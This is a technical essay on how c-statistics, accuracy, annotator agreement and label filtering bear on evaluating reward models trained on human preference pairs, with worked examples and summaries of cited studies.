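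One equation relates the two c-statistics and accuracy, and it follows from the table of sums. The winner-loser statistic is the share of the table's N × N cells whose sum is positive. Each cell is the sum of two margins, and there are three possible cases.

- Both margins come from correct rankings. This happens in a share a² of the cells, and every such sum is positive.
- Both margins come from mistakes. This happens in a share (1 − a)², and no such sum is positive.
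- One margin comes from a correct ranking and the other from a mistake. This happens in the remaining share, 2a(1 − a). The sum is positive when the correct ranking has the wider margin, and the proportion of these cells in which it does is, by definition, c_SW.

Adding up the positive cells gives

c_WL = a² + 2a(1 − a) × c_SW

For model A, the table has 16 cells of the first kind, 4 of the second and 16 of the third. The sum is positive in 16 + 0 + 10 = 26 of the 36 cells, which gives the same 0.722 as before. The equation also holds when margins are equal in size, because a sum of zero counts as half on both sides.

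Huo and Glickman state the identity in terms of counts. Their proof is longer because sports teams meet more than once, so they add up wins matchup by matchup.

Since a² is the same as a − a(1 − a), the identity can also take this form:

c_WL = a + a(1 − a) × (2c_SW − 1)

The winner-loser statistic is therefore accuracy plus a positive or negative term that depends on how the model's confidence is ordered. The last factor is the Gini coefficient of the strong-weak statistic. It is 1 if every correct ranking has a wider margin than every mistake, 0 if margin size is unrelated to correctness, and −1 if every mistake has a wider margin than every correct ranking.

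The factor a(1 − a) limits how far the winner-loser statistic can be from the model's accuracy, a. The factor is 0.25 at an accuracy of 0.5, 0.17 at 0.78, 0.09 at 0.90, and below 0.05 at 0.95, so the statistic and the accuracy are nearly equal for a very accurate model. The strong-weak statistic of the same model can be anything from 0 to 1.

The equation implies that the two c-statistics always rank models with the same accuracy in the same order. Any two of the three numbers (the accuracy and the two c-statistics) also determine the third, as long as the model has ranked at least one pair correctly and at least one wrongly. Huo and Glickman don't report accuracies for their four sports leagues, but the areas under their two curves are enough to calculate them.

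| League | Accuracy, from the identity | Strong-weak | Winner-loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball (MLB) | 0.58 | 0.568 | 0.609 |
| Ice hockey (NHL) | 0.62 | 0.584 | 0.662 |
| Basketball (NBA) | 0.68 | 0.633 | 0.735 |
| American football (NFL) | 0.73 | 0.747 | 0.825 |

These figures make the model look better than it would on new games, because it learned the teams' strengths from the same games. In every league the strong-weak statistic is above 0.5, so the favourites won more often when the predicted gap was wide, and the winner-loser statistic is higher than accuracy.

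The strong-weak statistic works less well as a measure of competitive balance. After standardising for the number of games, it ranks ice hockey as the most evenly matched league, whereas the winner-loser statistic ranks American football first. Huo and Glickman leave the discrepancy for further analysis. A likely reason is that c_SW leaves out how often the favourite wins, which is a large part of what people mean by an unbalanced league.

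### When the strong-weak statistic is the higher one

The winner-loser statistic is higher in all four leagues. Huo and Glickman prove that this must happen in the long run if every pair of teams meets equally often and the analyst knows the teams' true strengths. The two statistics are then equal only if all the teams are equally strong.

They conclude that paired comparison models are better at telling winners from losers than at telling strong winners from weak ones. The identity suggests a less flattering description. Consider only the cells of the table in which both margins have the same sign. The share of positive sums among them is

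a² / (a² + (1 − a)²)

which depends on accuracy alone. In the mixed cells, the share is c_SW. The winner-loser statistic is a weighted average of these two shares, so it lies between them. It exceeds c_SW whenever the first share does, and the first share is high for any model that is right well over half the time.

For the strong-weak statistic to be the higher one, it has to exceed that first share.

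| Accuracy | c_SW must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 0.78 | 0.93 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 |

Such values are impossible in the long run if the strengths are correct. The favourite in each matchup then wins with some probability q between 0.5 and 1, and accuracy is the average of these probabilities. For a given accuracy, c_SW is highest when some matchups are certain (q = 1) and the rest are coin tosses (q = 0.5).

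At an accuracy of 0.78, this means 56 certain matchups and 44 coin tosses in every 100. The coin tosses produce all 22 mistakes and 22 of the 78 correct predictions. The model's confidence in a correct prediction is higher than in any mistake if the matchup is certain, and the same if it is a coin toss. Counting ties as half, c_SW is (56 + 11)/78, or 0.86, which is below the 0.93 it would need.

Huo and Glickman's proof applies the same reasoning to every level of accuracy. If k of R matchups are certain and the rest are even, the distance to the point where the inequality would fail is proportional to k²(R − k)²/(R² + k²), which is never negative.

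The proof also holds under weaker assumptions. The schedule doesn't have to be balanced, because a matchup that takes place twice as often is equivalent to two matchups with the same q. The scores don't have to be correct either, as long as the model's favourites win at least half the time at every size of margin. In a large test set, then, the strong-weak statistic can be the higher one only if the model is wrong more often than right in some range of margins.

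Reward models' accuracy can fall below one half on difficult material. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) cites an accuracy of 46.6% for a leading open reward model on the hard subset of RM-Bench, where the better response has the less attractive style. Accuracy below one half wouldn't by itself make the inequality fail. Suppose half of a test set is easy pairs, all ranked correctly by wide margins, and the other half is hard pairs with narrow margins whose sizes are unrelated to correctness. The inequality then fails if accuracy on the hard half drops below about 41%. At 40%, overall accuracy is 0.70, c_SW is 0.857 and c_WL is 0.850.

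In a small test set it can also fail by chance, and six pairs are enough to show how strange the results can look.

### Three models and three rankings

Suppose two more reward models, B and C, score six pairs each.

| Model | Margins | Accuracy | Strong-weak | Winner-loser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2.0, +1.5, +0.8, +0.3, −0.5, −1.0 | 0.667 | 0.625 | 0.722 |
| B | +0.4, +0.6, +0.9, +1.2, +1.8, −2.5 | 0.833 | 0 | 0.694 |
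| C | +3.0, +2.0, +1.5, −0.2, −0.4, −0.6 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.750 |

Model B ranks only one pair wrongly, but by a wider margin than any pair it ranks correctly, so its strong-weak statistic is 0. Model C ranks half its pairs wrongly, always by a narrow margin, so its strong-weak statistic is 1. This is higher than its winner-loser statistic, so the inequality fails for C.

Accuracy ranks the models B, A, C, while both c-statistics rank them C, A, B. In the winner-loser case, the identity shows why the order reverses. Model B has an accuracy of 0.833 and loses 0.139, the largest penalty possible at that accuracy. Model C has an accuracy of 0.500 and gains 0.250, the largest bonus possible at any accuracy. Model A falls in between, gaining 0.056. The winner-loser c-statistics span only 0.056, compared with 0.333 for accuracy, but every difference between them favours the less accurate model.

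The strong-weak statistic can be even more misleading. If a developer reversed the sign of every score from model B, the model would be right on one pair in six, but c_SW would be 1 because that pair would have the widest margin.

Model B's 0 also depends heavily on the size of its only mistake. If that size had been 0.3 instead of 2.5, c_SW would have been 1 and c_WL 0.972, with accuracy unchanged. A reward model that makes few mistakes has few negative cases, so each one has a large effect on c_SW.

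Model B is the better choice for a developer who has to choose one response from every pair. Model C is still useful if the developer can leave some rankings unused, because three of its rankings are reliable and three are easy to recognise as doubtful.

### Comparing models by their own mistakes

The reversal in the table raises the question of whether comparing c_SW across models makes sense, and *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) argues that it doesn't. The paper studies image classifiers, for which researchers often compute an AUC to measure how well a classifier's confidence separates its correct answers from its errors. This is the strong-weak construction applied to images instead of preference pairs.

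They object that each model gets different images wrong, so each model creates its own classification problem. An AUC of 0.8 for one model and 0.7 for another doesn't show that the first model is better, because the second model's problem may be harder. Corbière (2022), in *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving*, repeats the warning and accepts the AUC only as a measure of a single model.

A small change to model C illustrates the objection. Suppose a new version ranks one more pair correctly, changing its margin from −0.6 to +0.1, and leaves the other five pairs unchanged. Accuracy rises from 0.500 to 0.667, but the strong-weak statistic falls from 1 to 0.75 because the corrected pair moves from the negative class to the positive class, where it has the narrowest margin.

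The winner-loser statistic rises in this example, from 0.750 to 0.778. It cannot fall when a single margin increases, because that can only raise the sums in the margin's row and column. Its classes come from the human verdicts and are the same for every model, so Ashukha and colleagues' objection doesn't apply to it directly. However, the weight of each pair in the statistic still depends on the model's own margins.

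*Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) answers a related criticism of comparing models in this way, that the AUC for a model's own errors rewards low accuracy. Across 484 image classifiers, the rank correlation between this AUC and accuracy was 0.03, and the model with the highest AUC had the fourth-highest accuracy. If low accuracy reliably raised the AUC, the correlation would have been negative.

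That result is reassuring about bias, but it doesn't resolve the objection about different classes. A correlation close to zero also means the AUC gave almost no information about which classifier was more accurate, so someone choosing between reward models could use it only alongside accuracy.

Ashukha and colleagues accept AUC comparisons when the classes are the same for every model, as when the task is to spot images from outside the training domain. When the classes are correct and incorrect predictions, researchers can keep them the same by holding the predictions fixed. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, had one language model answer factual questions and then applied several scoring methods to the same answers. The AUCs are comparable because the set of correct answers was the same for every method. A developer can likewise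 fix one reward model's predicted winners and compare different measures of confidence in them, such as the margin and the disagreement among several copies of the model.

Ashukha and colleagues' discussion suggests comparing different reward models with another tool, the accuracy-rejection curve, which shows a model's accuracy on the cases that remain after it has rejected its least confident ones. The curve compares models at the same number of rejected cases rather than the same confidence level, because confidence levels mean different things in different models. For example, doubling all of a reward model's scores doubles its margins but doesn't change their order.

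Here is the accuracy of each model when it keeps only its widest margins.

| Pairs kept | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Model B | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Model C | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Model C is the best choice for a developer who needs three labels, and model B for one who needs five or six. With four, the choice makes no difference. The average of each row, roughly the area under the curve, is 0.78 for A, 0.59 for B and 0.81 for C. This again puts C first, because the average gives keeping one pair the same weight as keeping all six. The full row is more useful than its average to anyone who knows how many labels they need.

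### Deciding which labels to keep

The objection does not apply when there is only one model. A developer can use a reward model to label a large stock of unlabelled pairs, but then has to decide which labels to keep, which to discard and which to send to a human. The classes that matter for this decision are exactly "the model was right" and "the model was wrong".

The strong-weak ROC curve, computed on a sample with human labels, helps with the planning. Suppose the developer keeps every label whose margin is wider than some cut-off. The true positive rate (TPR) at that cut-off is the share of the correct labels that the developer keeps. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of the mistakes that the developer keeps along with them. The accuracy of the kept labels is

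a × TPR / (a × TPR + (1 − a) × FPR)

With an accuracy of 0.78, the model labels 780 of the 1,000 pairs correctly and 220 incorrectly. A cut-off that keeps 60% of the correct labels and 20% of the mistakes would leave 468 correct labels and 44 mistakes, an accuracy of 0.91. If humans label the other 488 pairs, and we treat their labels as correct, only the 44 mistakes remain and the whole set is 95.6% accurate. If the 488 pairs sent to humans were chosen at random instead, about 113 mistakes would remain, for an accuracy of 88.7%.

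The same two rates would give a much worse result with a weaker model. At an accuracy of 0.60, 82% of the kept labels would be correct. A developer therefore needs to know the model's accuracy as well as the curve, and the curve's height at a particular cut-off is more useful than the area under it.

Several recent training methods select labels in roughly this way. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) comes closest to the strong-weak construction. Direct preference optimization trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but the trained model implies a reward for each response. For one part of the training, the paper's method replaces the recorded label with the predicted winner and excludes pairs whose predicted probability is below a threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, the margin must be at least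 1.39, so only pairs 1 and 2 from model A would qualify. At a threshold of 0.9, the margin must be at least 2.20, and no pairs would qualify.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) bases the cut-off on statistical uncertainty instead. It declares a tie if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two scores contains zero. In its examples, an interval from −1.138 to 1.183 counts as a tie, and one from 0.384 to 2.708 counts as a win. The margin needed for a win therefore depends on how precisely the reward model has estimated the difference.

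Other methods start with pairs whose labels are of uncertain quality and use the margin to check them. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses all three of the developer's options. It labels every pair with a general-purpose language model, trains a reward model on those labels, and then ranks the pairs by the margin in favour of the label each was given.

The procedure keeps the labels at the top of this ranking, where the reward model strongly agrees with them. It reverses those at the bottom, where the model strongly disagrees, without human review. Human annotators then label pairs starting just above that bottom region, and the procedure trains a new reward model on the corrected data and repeats. On two preference data sets, the procedure matched the quality of full human annotation with 6–7% of the human work.

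Someone has to test the assumption that the top group is reliable. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues have users check a small sample from it, less than 0.1% of the data, before going further. A reward model like B, whose most confident ranking is its worst mistake, would fail this check if the sample included that pair.

The cut-off doesn't have to be strict. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs and trained on a curated 26 million. In the large-scale stage, they kept a pair without further checks if their reward model gave its existing label a probability above 0.5, and had language models re-annotate the rest. A probability above 0.5 only means that the margin is positive, so the filter depends on the reward model's accuracy and not on the strong-weak statistic.

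An earlier stage of the same project did use the size of the margin. For each human-verified pair, Liu, Zeng and colleagues retrieved similar pairs for annotation, and retrieved more of them when the reward model had done worse on the verified pair. They retrieved eight if the model got the pair wrong, four if it got the pair right with a probability of 0.6, and one if it got the pair right with a probability of 0.95.

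*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) compares a looser filter with a stricter one. Each pair contains a response from a newer version of a language model, which is treated as preferred, and one from the previous version. The looser filter removes a pair only if the reward model scores the older response higher by more than a set margin. The stricter filter keeps a pair only if the reward model scores the newer response higher by at least that margin. With model A's margins and a cut-off of 0.6, the looser filter would remove pair 6 and the stricter one would keep only pairs 1, 2 and 3.

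### Accurate labels and useful ones

Keeping the pairs with the widest margins gives the most accurate labels when c_SW is high, but the reward model learns least from those pairs. At a margin of 2.2, the slope of the Bradley-Terry loss is a fifth of its slope at a margin of zero.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) therefore filters in the opposite direction. It generates extra training pairs with known target labels, and keeps a pair with a preferred response only if the existing reward model gives that response a probability below 0.8. This leaves the pairs on which the model is uncertain or wrong. The method requires trustworthy labels from another source. If the reward model supplied the labels, the filter would select the labels most likely to be wrong.

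Xu, Lu and colleagues point out that sending pairs with narrow margins to a human for a reliable label may not always avoid the problem, because it depends on why the margin is narrow. If the reward model has seen little similar training data, a better judge can help. If people really do disagree about the two responses, another verdict adds little.

They tried to separate the two by measuring how far a pair lies from the reward model's training data. They sent pairs with high uncertainty on this measure to DeepSeek-R1, a stronger but slower language model, to judge. On RewardBench, the reward model alone was 87.3% accurate. Sending the most uncertain 9% of pairs to the judge raised this to 89.2%, compared with 87.5% for the same number of random pairs. Sending 42% of pairs raised it to 91.6%, compared with 89.1% for random pairs. Xu, Lu and colleagues suggest that human annotators could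 replace the judge. They compared their method with random selection, so we don't know how well selecting pairs by the margin would have worked.

In an experiment that did test the margin, it was little better than random choice at picking which prompts should get a second opinion. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts, and measured the quality of the top-scored response against reference labels. A quarter of the prompts could get an expensive second opinion. Choosing the prompts with the narrowest gap between the top two scores gave an average quality of 0.796, compared with 0.795 for random choice and 0.834 for the best possible choice.

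Part of the explanation is that the judge used only about 20 different scores, so the top two were tied on 99% of the prompts. A reward model with continuous scores would rarely produce ties. The other part is that the expected gain from a second opinion is the probability that the model is wrong multiplied by the loss if it is wrong. In Landesberg's data, the model made slightly fewer errors when the gap was wide, but those errors tended to cause larger losses, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

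The strong-weak statistic covers only the first of these factors because it counts every mistake equally. A measure of confidence can do better if it is also related to the second. In a follow-up on 500 prompts, Landesberg asked the judge for a 95% confidence interval around each score. Prompts with wider intervals had somewhat more errors, and those errors were clearly more serious. Choosing prompts by interval width captured 26% of the possible gain over random choice, while choosing them by the gap between the scores captured 5%.

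## What a perfect reward model would score

People disagree about which of two responses is better, and the same person may choose differently on another day. Even a reward model that predicted exactly how likely people are to prefer each response would therefore get some preference pairs wrong. If 75% of people prefer response A to response B, the model does best by scoring A higher, but a quarter of verdicts will favor B. How far a perfect model scores below 1 depends on the pairs in the test set.

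### Two test sets with the same accuracy

Let q be the probability that a random person prefers the more popular response in a pair. It is 0.5 when opinion is evenly split and 1 when everyone agrees. The perfect model always scores the more popular response higher, so its expected accuracy is the average of q over the test set.

In a uniform test set of 1,000 pairs, q is 0.75 for every pair. The perfect model gets 750 pairs right, and its margin is 1.10 in size on every pair. Every comparison between a correct ranking and a mistake is therefore a tie, so the strong-weak c-statistic is 0.50. The winner-loser c-statistic equals accuracy, 0.75, because all the margins have the same size.

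In a mixed test set where half the pairs are easy (q = 0.95) and half are hard (q = 0.55), the perfect model's margins have an absolute value of 2.94 on the easy pairs and 0.20 on the hard ones. The expected results are as follows.

| | Ranked correctly | Ranked wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 500 easy pairs | 475 | 25 |
| 500 hard pairs | 275 | 225 |

Accuracy is again 0.75. There are 750 × 250 = 187,500 comparisons between a correct ranking and a mistake. The correct ranking has the wider margin in 106,875 of them, and 73,750 are ties. The strong-weak statistic is therefore 0.767, and the identity linking the two statistics gives 0.85 for the winner-loser statistic.

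A perfect model therefore has a strong-weak statistic of 0.50 and a winner-loser statistic of 0.75 on the uniform set, but 0.767 and 0.85 on the mixed set. A worse model can score higher than a perfect one if it is tested on a more varied set. For example, a model might be as good as possible on the mixed set's easy pairs but guess on the hard ones, still with narrow margins of equal size. Its accuracy would be 0.725, its winner-loser statistic 0.84 and its strong-weak statistic 0.78. Both c-statistics are higher than the perfect model's on the uniform set, and the strong-weak statistic is also higher than the perfect model's on the mixed set, because the extra mistakes all have narrow margins.

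For a perfect model with accuracy a, the winner-loser statistic can range from a, when all pairs are equally hard, to 1 − 2(1 − a)², when every pair is either a certainty or a coin toss. At an accuracy of 0.75, the winner-loser statistic ranges from 0.75 to 0.875 and the strong-weak statistic from 0.50 to 0.83. Comparing either c-statistic across data sets therefore requires knowing the mix of easy and hard pairs.

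### Benchmarks from medicine

Medical risk scores have the same problem. In *Risk prediction for individual patients*, Van Dalen (2026) simulated 100,000 people at a time, gave each a risk between 0 and 1, and had each fall ill with exactly that probability. The risk score was therefore perfect by construction. Its AUC ranged from 0.67, when most risks were near the middle, to 0.93, when most were near 0 or 1.

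Two of these simulations correspond to preference pairs. If q is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, entering each pair in both orders gives probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Van Dalen reports an AUC of 0.83 for that distribution, which is the perfect model's winner-loser statistic. Relabelling by the predicted winner leaves only the probabilities between 0.5 and 1, for which van Dalen reports an AUC of 0.72. A perfect model's accuracy is again 0.75, as in the two earlier test sets, but the c-statistics are different.

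Van Dalen adds that a tool with a higher AUC than the perfect score must be inaccurate, but this is true only if the risks are fixed. A blood test might split a group of patients with a 25% risk into some who will almost certainly fall ill and others who almost certainly won't, and the AUC would rise legitimately. The q of a preference pair likewise depends on the information available to the model. If three quarters of people always prefer concise answers and the rest always prefer detailed ones, q is 0.75 for a model given only the responses, but a model also told who is judging could be right every time.

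A developer who doesn't know q can still estimate the c-statistic a model would have if its own probabilities were correct. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, call this the model-based c-statistic. The developer draws new outcomes at random from the model's predicted probabilities, computes the c-statistic, and repeats this at least 100 times.

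In one of their simulations, the model was correct but the new patients were less varied than the original ones. The c-statistic fell from 0.92 to 0.88, and the benchmark was also 0.88 to 0.89, so the fall came from the change in patients. They also tested a model of deaths after brain injury on 14 further data sets, where the benchmark ranged from 0.69 to 0.80 because some groups of patients were more varied than others.

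The benchmark for the winner-loser statistic requires no simulation, because each pair's weight depends only on the size of its margin. It is the sum, over all pairs, of the predicted winner's probability times the pair's weight. For model A's six pairs, this gives 0.78, compared with the 0.72 the model scored. Huo and Glickman derive the same formula as the long-run value of their statistic when every matchup is equally frequent and the strengths are known.

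This benchmark isn't a ceiling, since a model that gives every response the same score has a benchmark of 0.5 and meets it. A model can also fall short of its benchmark for a reason that better ranking wouldn't fix. In another simulation by Nieboer and colleagues, the benchmark was 0.96 and the model scored 0.92, but refitting the model to the new patients still gave 0.92. The model had already ranked the patients as well as its one predictor allowed, but its probabilities were too extreme.

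### What the sports leagues measure

Huo and Glickman deliberately use this dependence on the mix when they treat the areas for the four sports leagues as a measure of competitive balance. The area is 0.74 for basketball and 0.61 for baseball because basketball has more one-sided matchups, so the gap doesn't show that Bradley-Terry is a better model of basketball. Likewise, if a reward model scores 0.74 on one set of preference pairs and 0.61 on another, the gap alone doesn't show that it models the first set better.

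The areas are too high because Huo and Glickman tested the model on the same games they had fitted it to. We can estimate the effect by imagining a league of identical teams in which every game is a coin toss. A perfect model would rate every team equally and score 0.50. A fitted model would rate the teams by their wins, including the win in the game being tested, so it would tend to score above 0.50.

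If each team plays G games, the winner of a random game finishes the season, on average, with one more win than the loser. The other G − 1 games of each team add noise to this lead with variance (G − 1)/2. The winner-loser statistic depends on the sum of two such leads, which has mean 2 and variance G − 1. The expected area is therefore about Φ(2/√(G − 1)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

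| League | Games per team | Winner-loser | Expected for identical teams | Standardised | Standardised, divided by 0.80 | Relative standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball | 162 | 0.609 | 0.56 | 1.387 | 1.74 | 1.81 |
| Ice hockey | 82 | 0.662 | 0.59 | 1.467 | 1.84 | 1.82 |
| Basketball | 82 | 0.735 | 0.59 | 2.128 | 2.67 | 2.70 |
| American football | 16 | 0.825 | 0.70 | 1.300 | 1.63 | 1.60 |

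The effect is by far the largest in football, which has the shortest season.

The calculation also explains why Huo and Glickman's standardisation works. Subtracting 0.5 and multiplying by √G turns the area for identical teams into about 0.80 in every league. Dividing the standardised areas by 0.80 gives almost exactly the relative standard deviations in the last column, which compare the spread of the teams' win percentages with the spread that luck alone would produce. For these four leagues, the standardised winner-loser area adds little information to the spread of win percentages.

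### How often people agree

Nobody knows q for a real preference pair, but agreement between annotators gives some information about it. Let d = 2q − 1, so that d is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a certainty. Two random people make the same choice with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals (1 + d²)/2. Averaging over the test set gives

agreement = (1 + average of d²) / 2

perfect accuracy = (1 + average of d) / 2

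A perfect reward model has an accuracy of 0.75 on both sets, although agreement is 0.625 in the uniform set and 0.705 in the mixed one. An agreement rate A therefore gives only a range for the highest accuracy a model can reach. That maximum is lowest, at A, if every pair is either a certainty or a coin toss, and highest, at (1 + √(2A − 1))/2, if all pairs are equally hard.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has the largest recent sample. Three experts judged each of its 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. Agreement was also about 71% in *GDPval* (2025), where professionals compared pieces of work from their own occupations. It was around 80% in a check on 5% of the 1,331 legal pairs in *LegalRewardBench* (2026), but only 56.0% in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026),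 where people chose the more persuasive of two arguments.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of answers to their own chatbot queries and repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time, so some of the noise comes from inconsistency in each person's judgments rather than differences between people.

| Comparison | Agreement | Ceiling on accuracy against a single verdict |
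|---|---|---|
| Legal answers (*LegalRewardBench*) | about 80% | 0.80 to 0.89 |
| Research reports (Lv and colleagues) | 71.4% | 0.71 to 0.83 |
| Professional work (*GDPval*) | about 71% | 0.71 to 0.82 |
| Same person, three days later (*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*) | 68.0% | 0.68 to 0.80 |
| Persuasive arguments (*STATe-of-Thoughts*) | 56.0% | 0.56 to 0.67 |

These ranges assume two options and independent votes. When annotators can also declare a tie, the agreement rate understates how consistent they are about which response is better. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), 63% of the disagreements were between a tie and a decisive choice.

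The 71.4% that Lv and colleagues treat as a practical upper bound for any model trained on their labels is the ceiling only in the worst case, where experts would always agree on some pairs and choose at random on all the others. Their labels are also majority votes of three, which are less noisy than single votes. If all the pairs were equally hard, a perfect model would match 92% of those majority labels. Their best model reached 65.7%, and they conclude that most of its remaining errors come from ambiguous pairs, but its score could be 6 or 26 points below a perfect model's, depending on how difficulty varies across the pairs.

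*STATe-of-Thoughts* shows that a model can exceed the rate at which two humans agree in practice. Its language model matched the human majority on 72.0% of the pairs, even though two humans agreed on only 56.0%. Liu and colleagues found something similar when building the Skywork preference data. Human annotators without language-model tools matched a reference set of human labels 76–81% of the time, while combining humans, language models and retrieved examples raised this to 84–93%.

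The agreement rate is more informative about the winner-loser statistic. In the perfect model's case, the sum of two margins takes its sign from the pair with the larger d, so

perfect winner-loser = (1 + average of the larger d in two random pairs) / 2

Agreement and the winner-loser statistic both give more weight to clear-cut pairs. If the agreement rate is 71.4%, a perfect reward model's winner-loser statistic must lie between 0.83 and 0.88, a range less than half as wide as accuracy's. The agreement rate barely constrains the model's strong-weak statistic, which would be 0.50 if all pairs were equally hard and 0.80 if they were a mixture of certainties and coin tosses.

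Narrowing these ranges would take at least four votes per pair. Three votes split either 3–0 or 2–1, so the share of unanimous pairs and the agreement rate determine each other, and only a fourth vote adds information about the mix. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) lists four public data sets with several annotations per pair: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. The share of votes in each pair is not a reliable estimate of its q, because three votes on an evenly split pair would be unanimous a quarter of the time, giving an estimate of 0 or 1.

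### When q depends on the judging

The ceiling can also change while the responses stay the same. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), which covers questions about images, better instructions for annotators raised the share of comparisons without disagreement from 0.63 to 0.75.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes two reasons for a verdict near 50–50. The responses may be about equally good, or one may be much better in a way that is hard to notice, for example because the other is fluent but contains a subtle factual error. Closer reading would leave q near 0.5 in the first case and raise it in the second. In the second case, a model that perfectly predicts hurried annotators would predict careful ones imperfectly.

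Uneven attention creates another difficulty when a prompt has three or more responses. Suppose people prefer A to B with probability 0.60, A to C with probability 0.60, and B to C with probability 0.88. Bradley-Terry score differences add up, so the probabilities for A over B and B over C imply a probability of 0.92 for A over C, and no set of scores can match all three. Xing shows that the best-fitting scores put B above A, although most people prefer A. If the three comparisons are equally common, this model is right 63% of the time, while a model that always picks the majority's choice is right 69% of the time. This conflict can't arise with only two responses per prompt, because some score difference matches any single probability.

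Xing found inconsistencies of this kind in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, and they were larger than chance would explain. A network trained on such data in the usual way can fall short of the ceiling no matter how much of it there is.

### Filtering the pairs

Developers often remove pairs on which people disagree. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* started with 673 pairs that had a preferred response and kept only the 291 in which the person had called one response "much better". When comparisons were repeated, people stuck to their "much better" choices 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% for "slightly better". The reward model's accuracy on the 291 pairs was 72.8%, which the paper describes as approaching human consistency. By the formula above, however, 73.9% consistency allows a ceiling of up to 0.85. The 73.9% figure also comes from only 46 comparisons,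 so its standard error is more than 6 points.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collect three to five ratings per pair, keep the three that agree best, and drop the pair if those three differ by more than two points. Agreement among the remaining ratings is very high, with a weighted kappa (which corrects for chance) of 0.89, but some of it comes from the selection. If five people chose between two responses by tossing coins, at least three would always agree, and keeping three that agreed would give perfect agreement. The effect is weaker on the finer scale that Wang and colleagues used, but they also credit the filtering with part of the result. An estimate of q from the retained votes would be too high.

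Comparing the two test sets shows how filtering affects a perfect model's score. Suppose three people judge each pair, and the developer keeps only the pairs on which all three agree, with their choice as the label.

| Test set | Accuracy | Strong-weak | Winner-loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, all pairs | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Uniform, unanimous pairs | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Mixed, all pairs | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
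| Mixed, unanimous pairs | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Mixed, easy pairs only | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

In the uniform set, accuracy rises by 21 points only because the filter discards most of the labels that went against the majority. The pairs that remain are no easier than those removed. In the mixed set, the filter also raises the share of easy pairs from half to 77%.

Accuracy and the winner-loser statistic rise in every case, but the strong-weak statistic can fall. It would drop from 0.77 to 0.50 if the developer could identify and remove all the hard pairs, because the remaining pairs would be equally easy.

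Some benchmarks remove easy pairs as well as hard ones. *DeepResearch RewardBench* excludes pairs of reports whose quality scores differ by more than 10 points out of 100, and it discards pairs on which annotators can't reach a consensus. Initial agreement was 63%, and it rose to about 85% after the annotators discussed their differences. The formula for the ceiling doesn't apply to the 85% figure because the votes were no longer independent.

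Wang and colleagues point out that the best models exceed 95% accuracy on the original RewardBench. If the labels were single human verdicts, a model could score that high only if annotators agreed on more than 90% of pairs, well above any rate in the table of agreement figures. RewardBench must therefore contain mostly clear-cut pairs, and Liu and colleagues likewise noticed a strong preference signal when they read through the pairs in several test sets. The same model could score 95% on RewardBench and 75% on unfiltered human choices.

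A developer can select clearer pairs without also making the labels less noisy by filtering on one group of votes and testing on new votes. With a fourth person's choice as the label, the perfect model's accuracy on the unanimous pairs would be 0.75 in the uniform set and 0.86 in the mixed set. The increase in the mixed set then comes entirely from the change in the pairs.

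## Comparing scores across prompts

Some papers report an AUC that needs no reference response and is computed from the raw scores. Each response gets its own row, labelled 1 if it was chosen and 0 if it was rejected, so 1,000 preference pairs give 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative cases. This pooled AUC is the probability that a randomly drawn chosen response scores higher than a randomly drawn rejected one. The two responses usually answer different prompts.

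Pooled AUC uses the scores themselves, with "chosen" and "rejected" as the two classes. This seems to avoid the labelling problem, but the result depends on whether a score of 2 means the same thing for a poem as for an answer about tax, and training on preference pairs does nothing to ensure that it does. The winner-loser c-statistic also compares winners and losers from different pairs, but it uses margins, which measure each response against its own rival.

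### Prompt offsets

Bradley-Terry probabilities depend only on score differences, so the scores for each prompt can include an arbitrary constant, called the prompt offset. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the offset as a function c(x) of the prompt x and proves that the rewards r(x, y) and r(x, y) + c(x) give identical probabilities for any two responses y to the same prompt.

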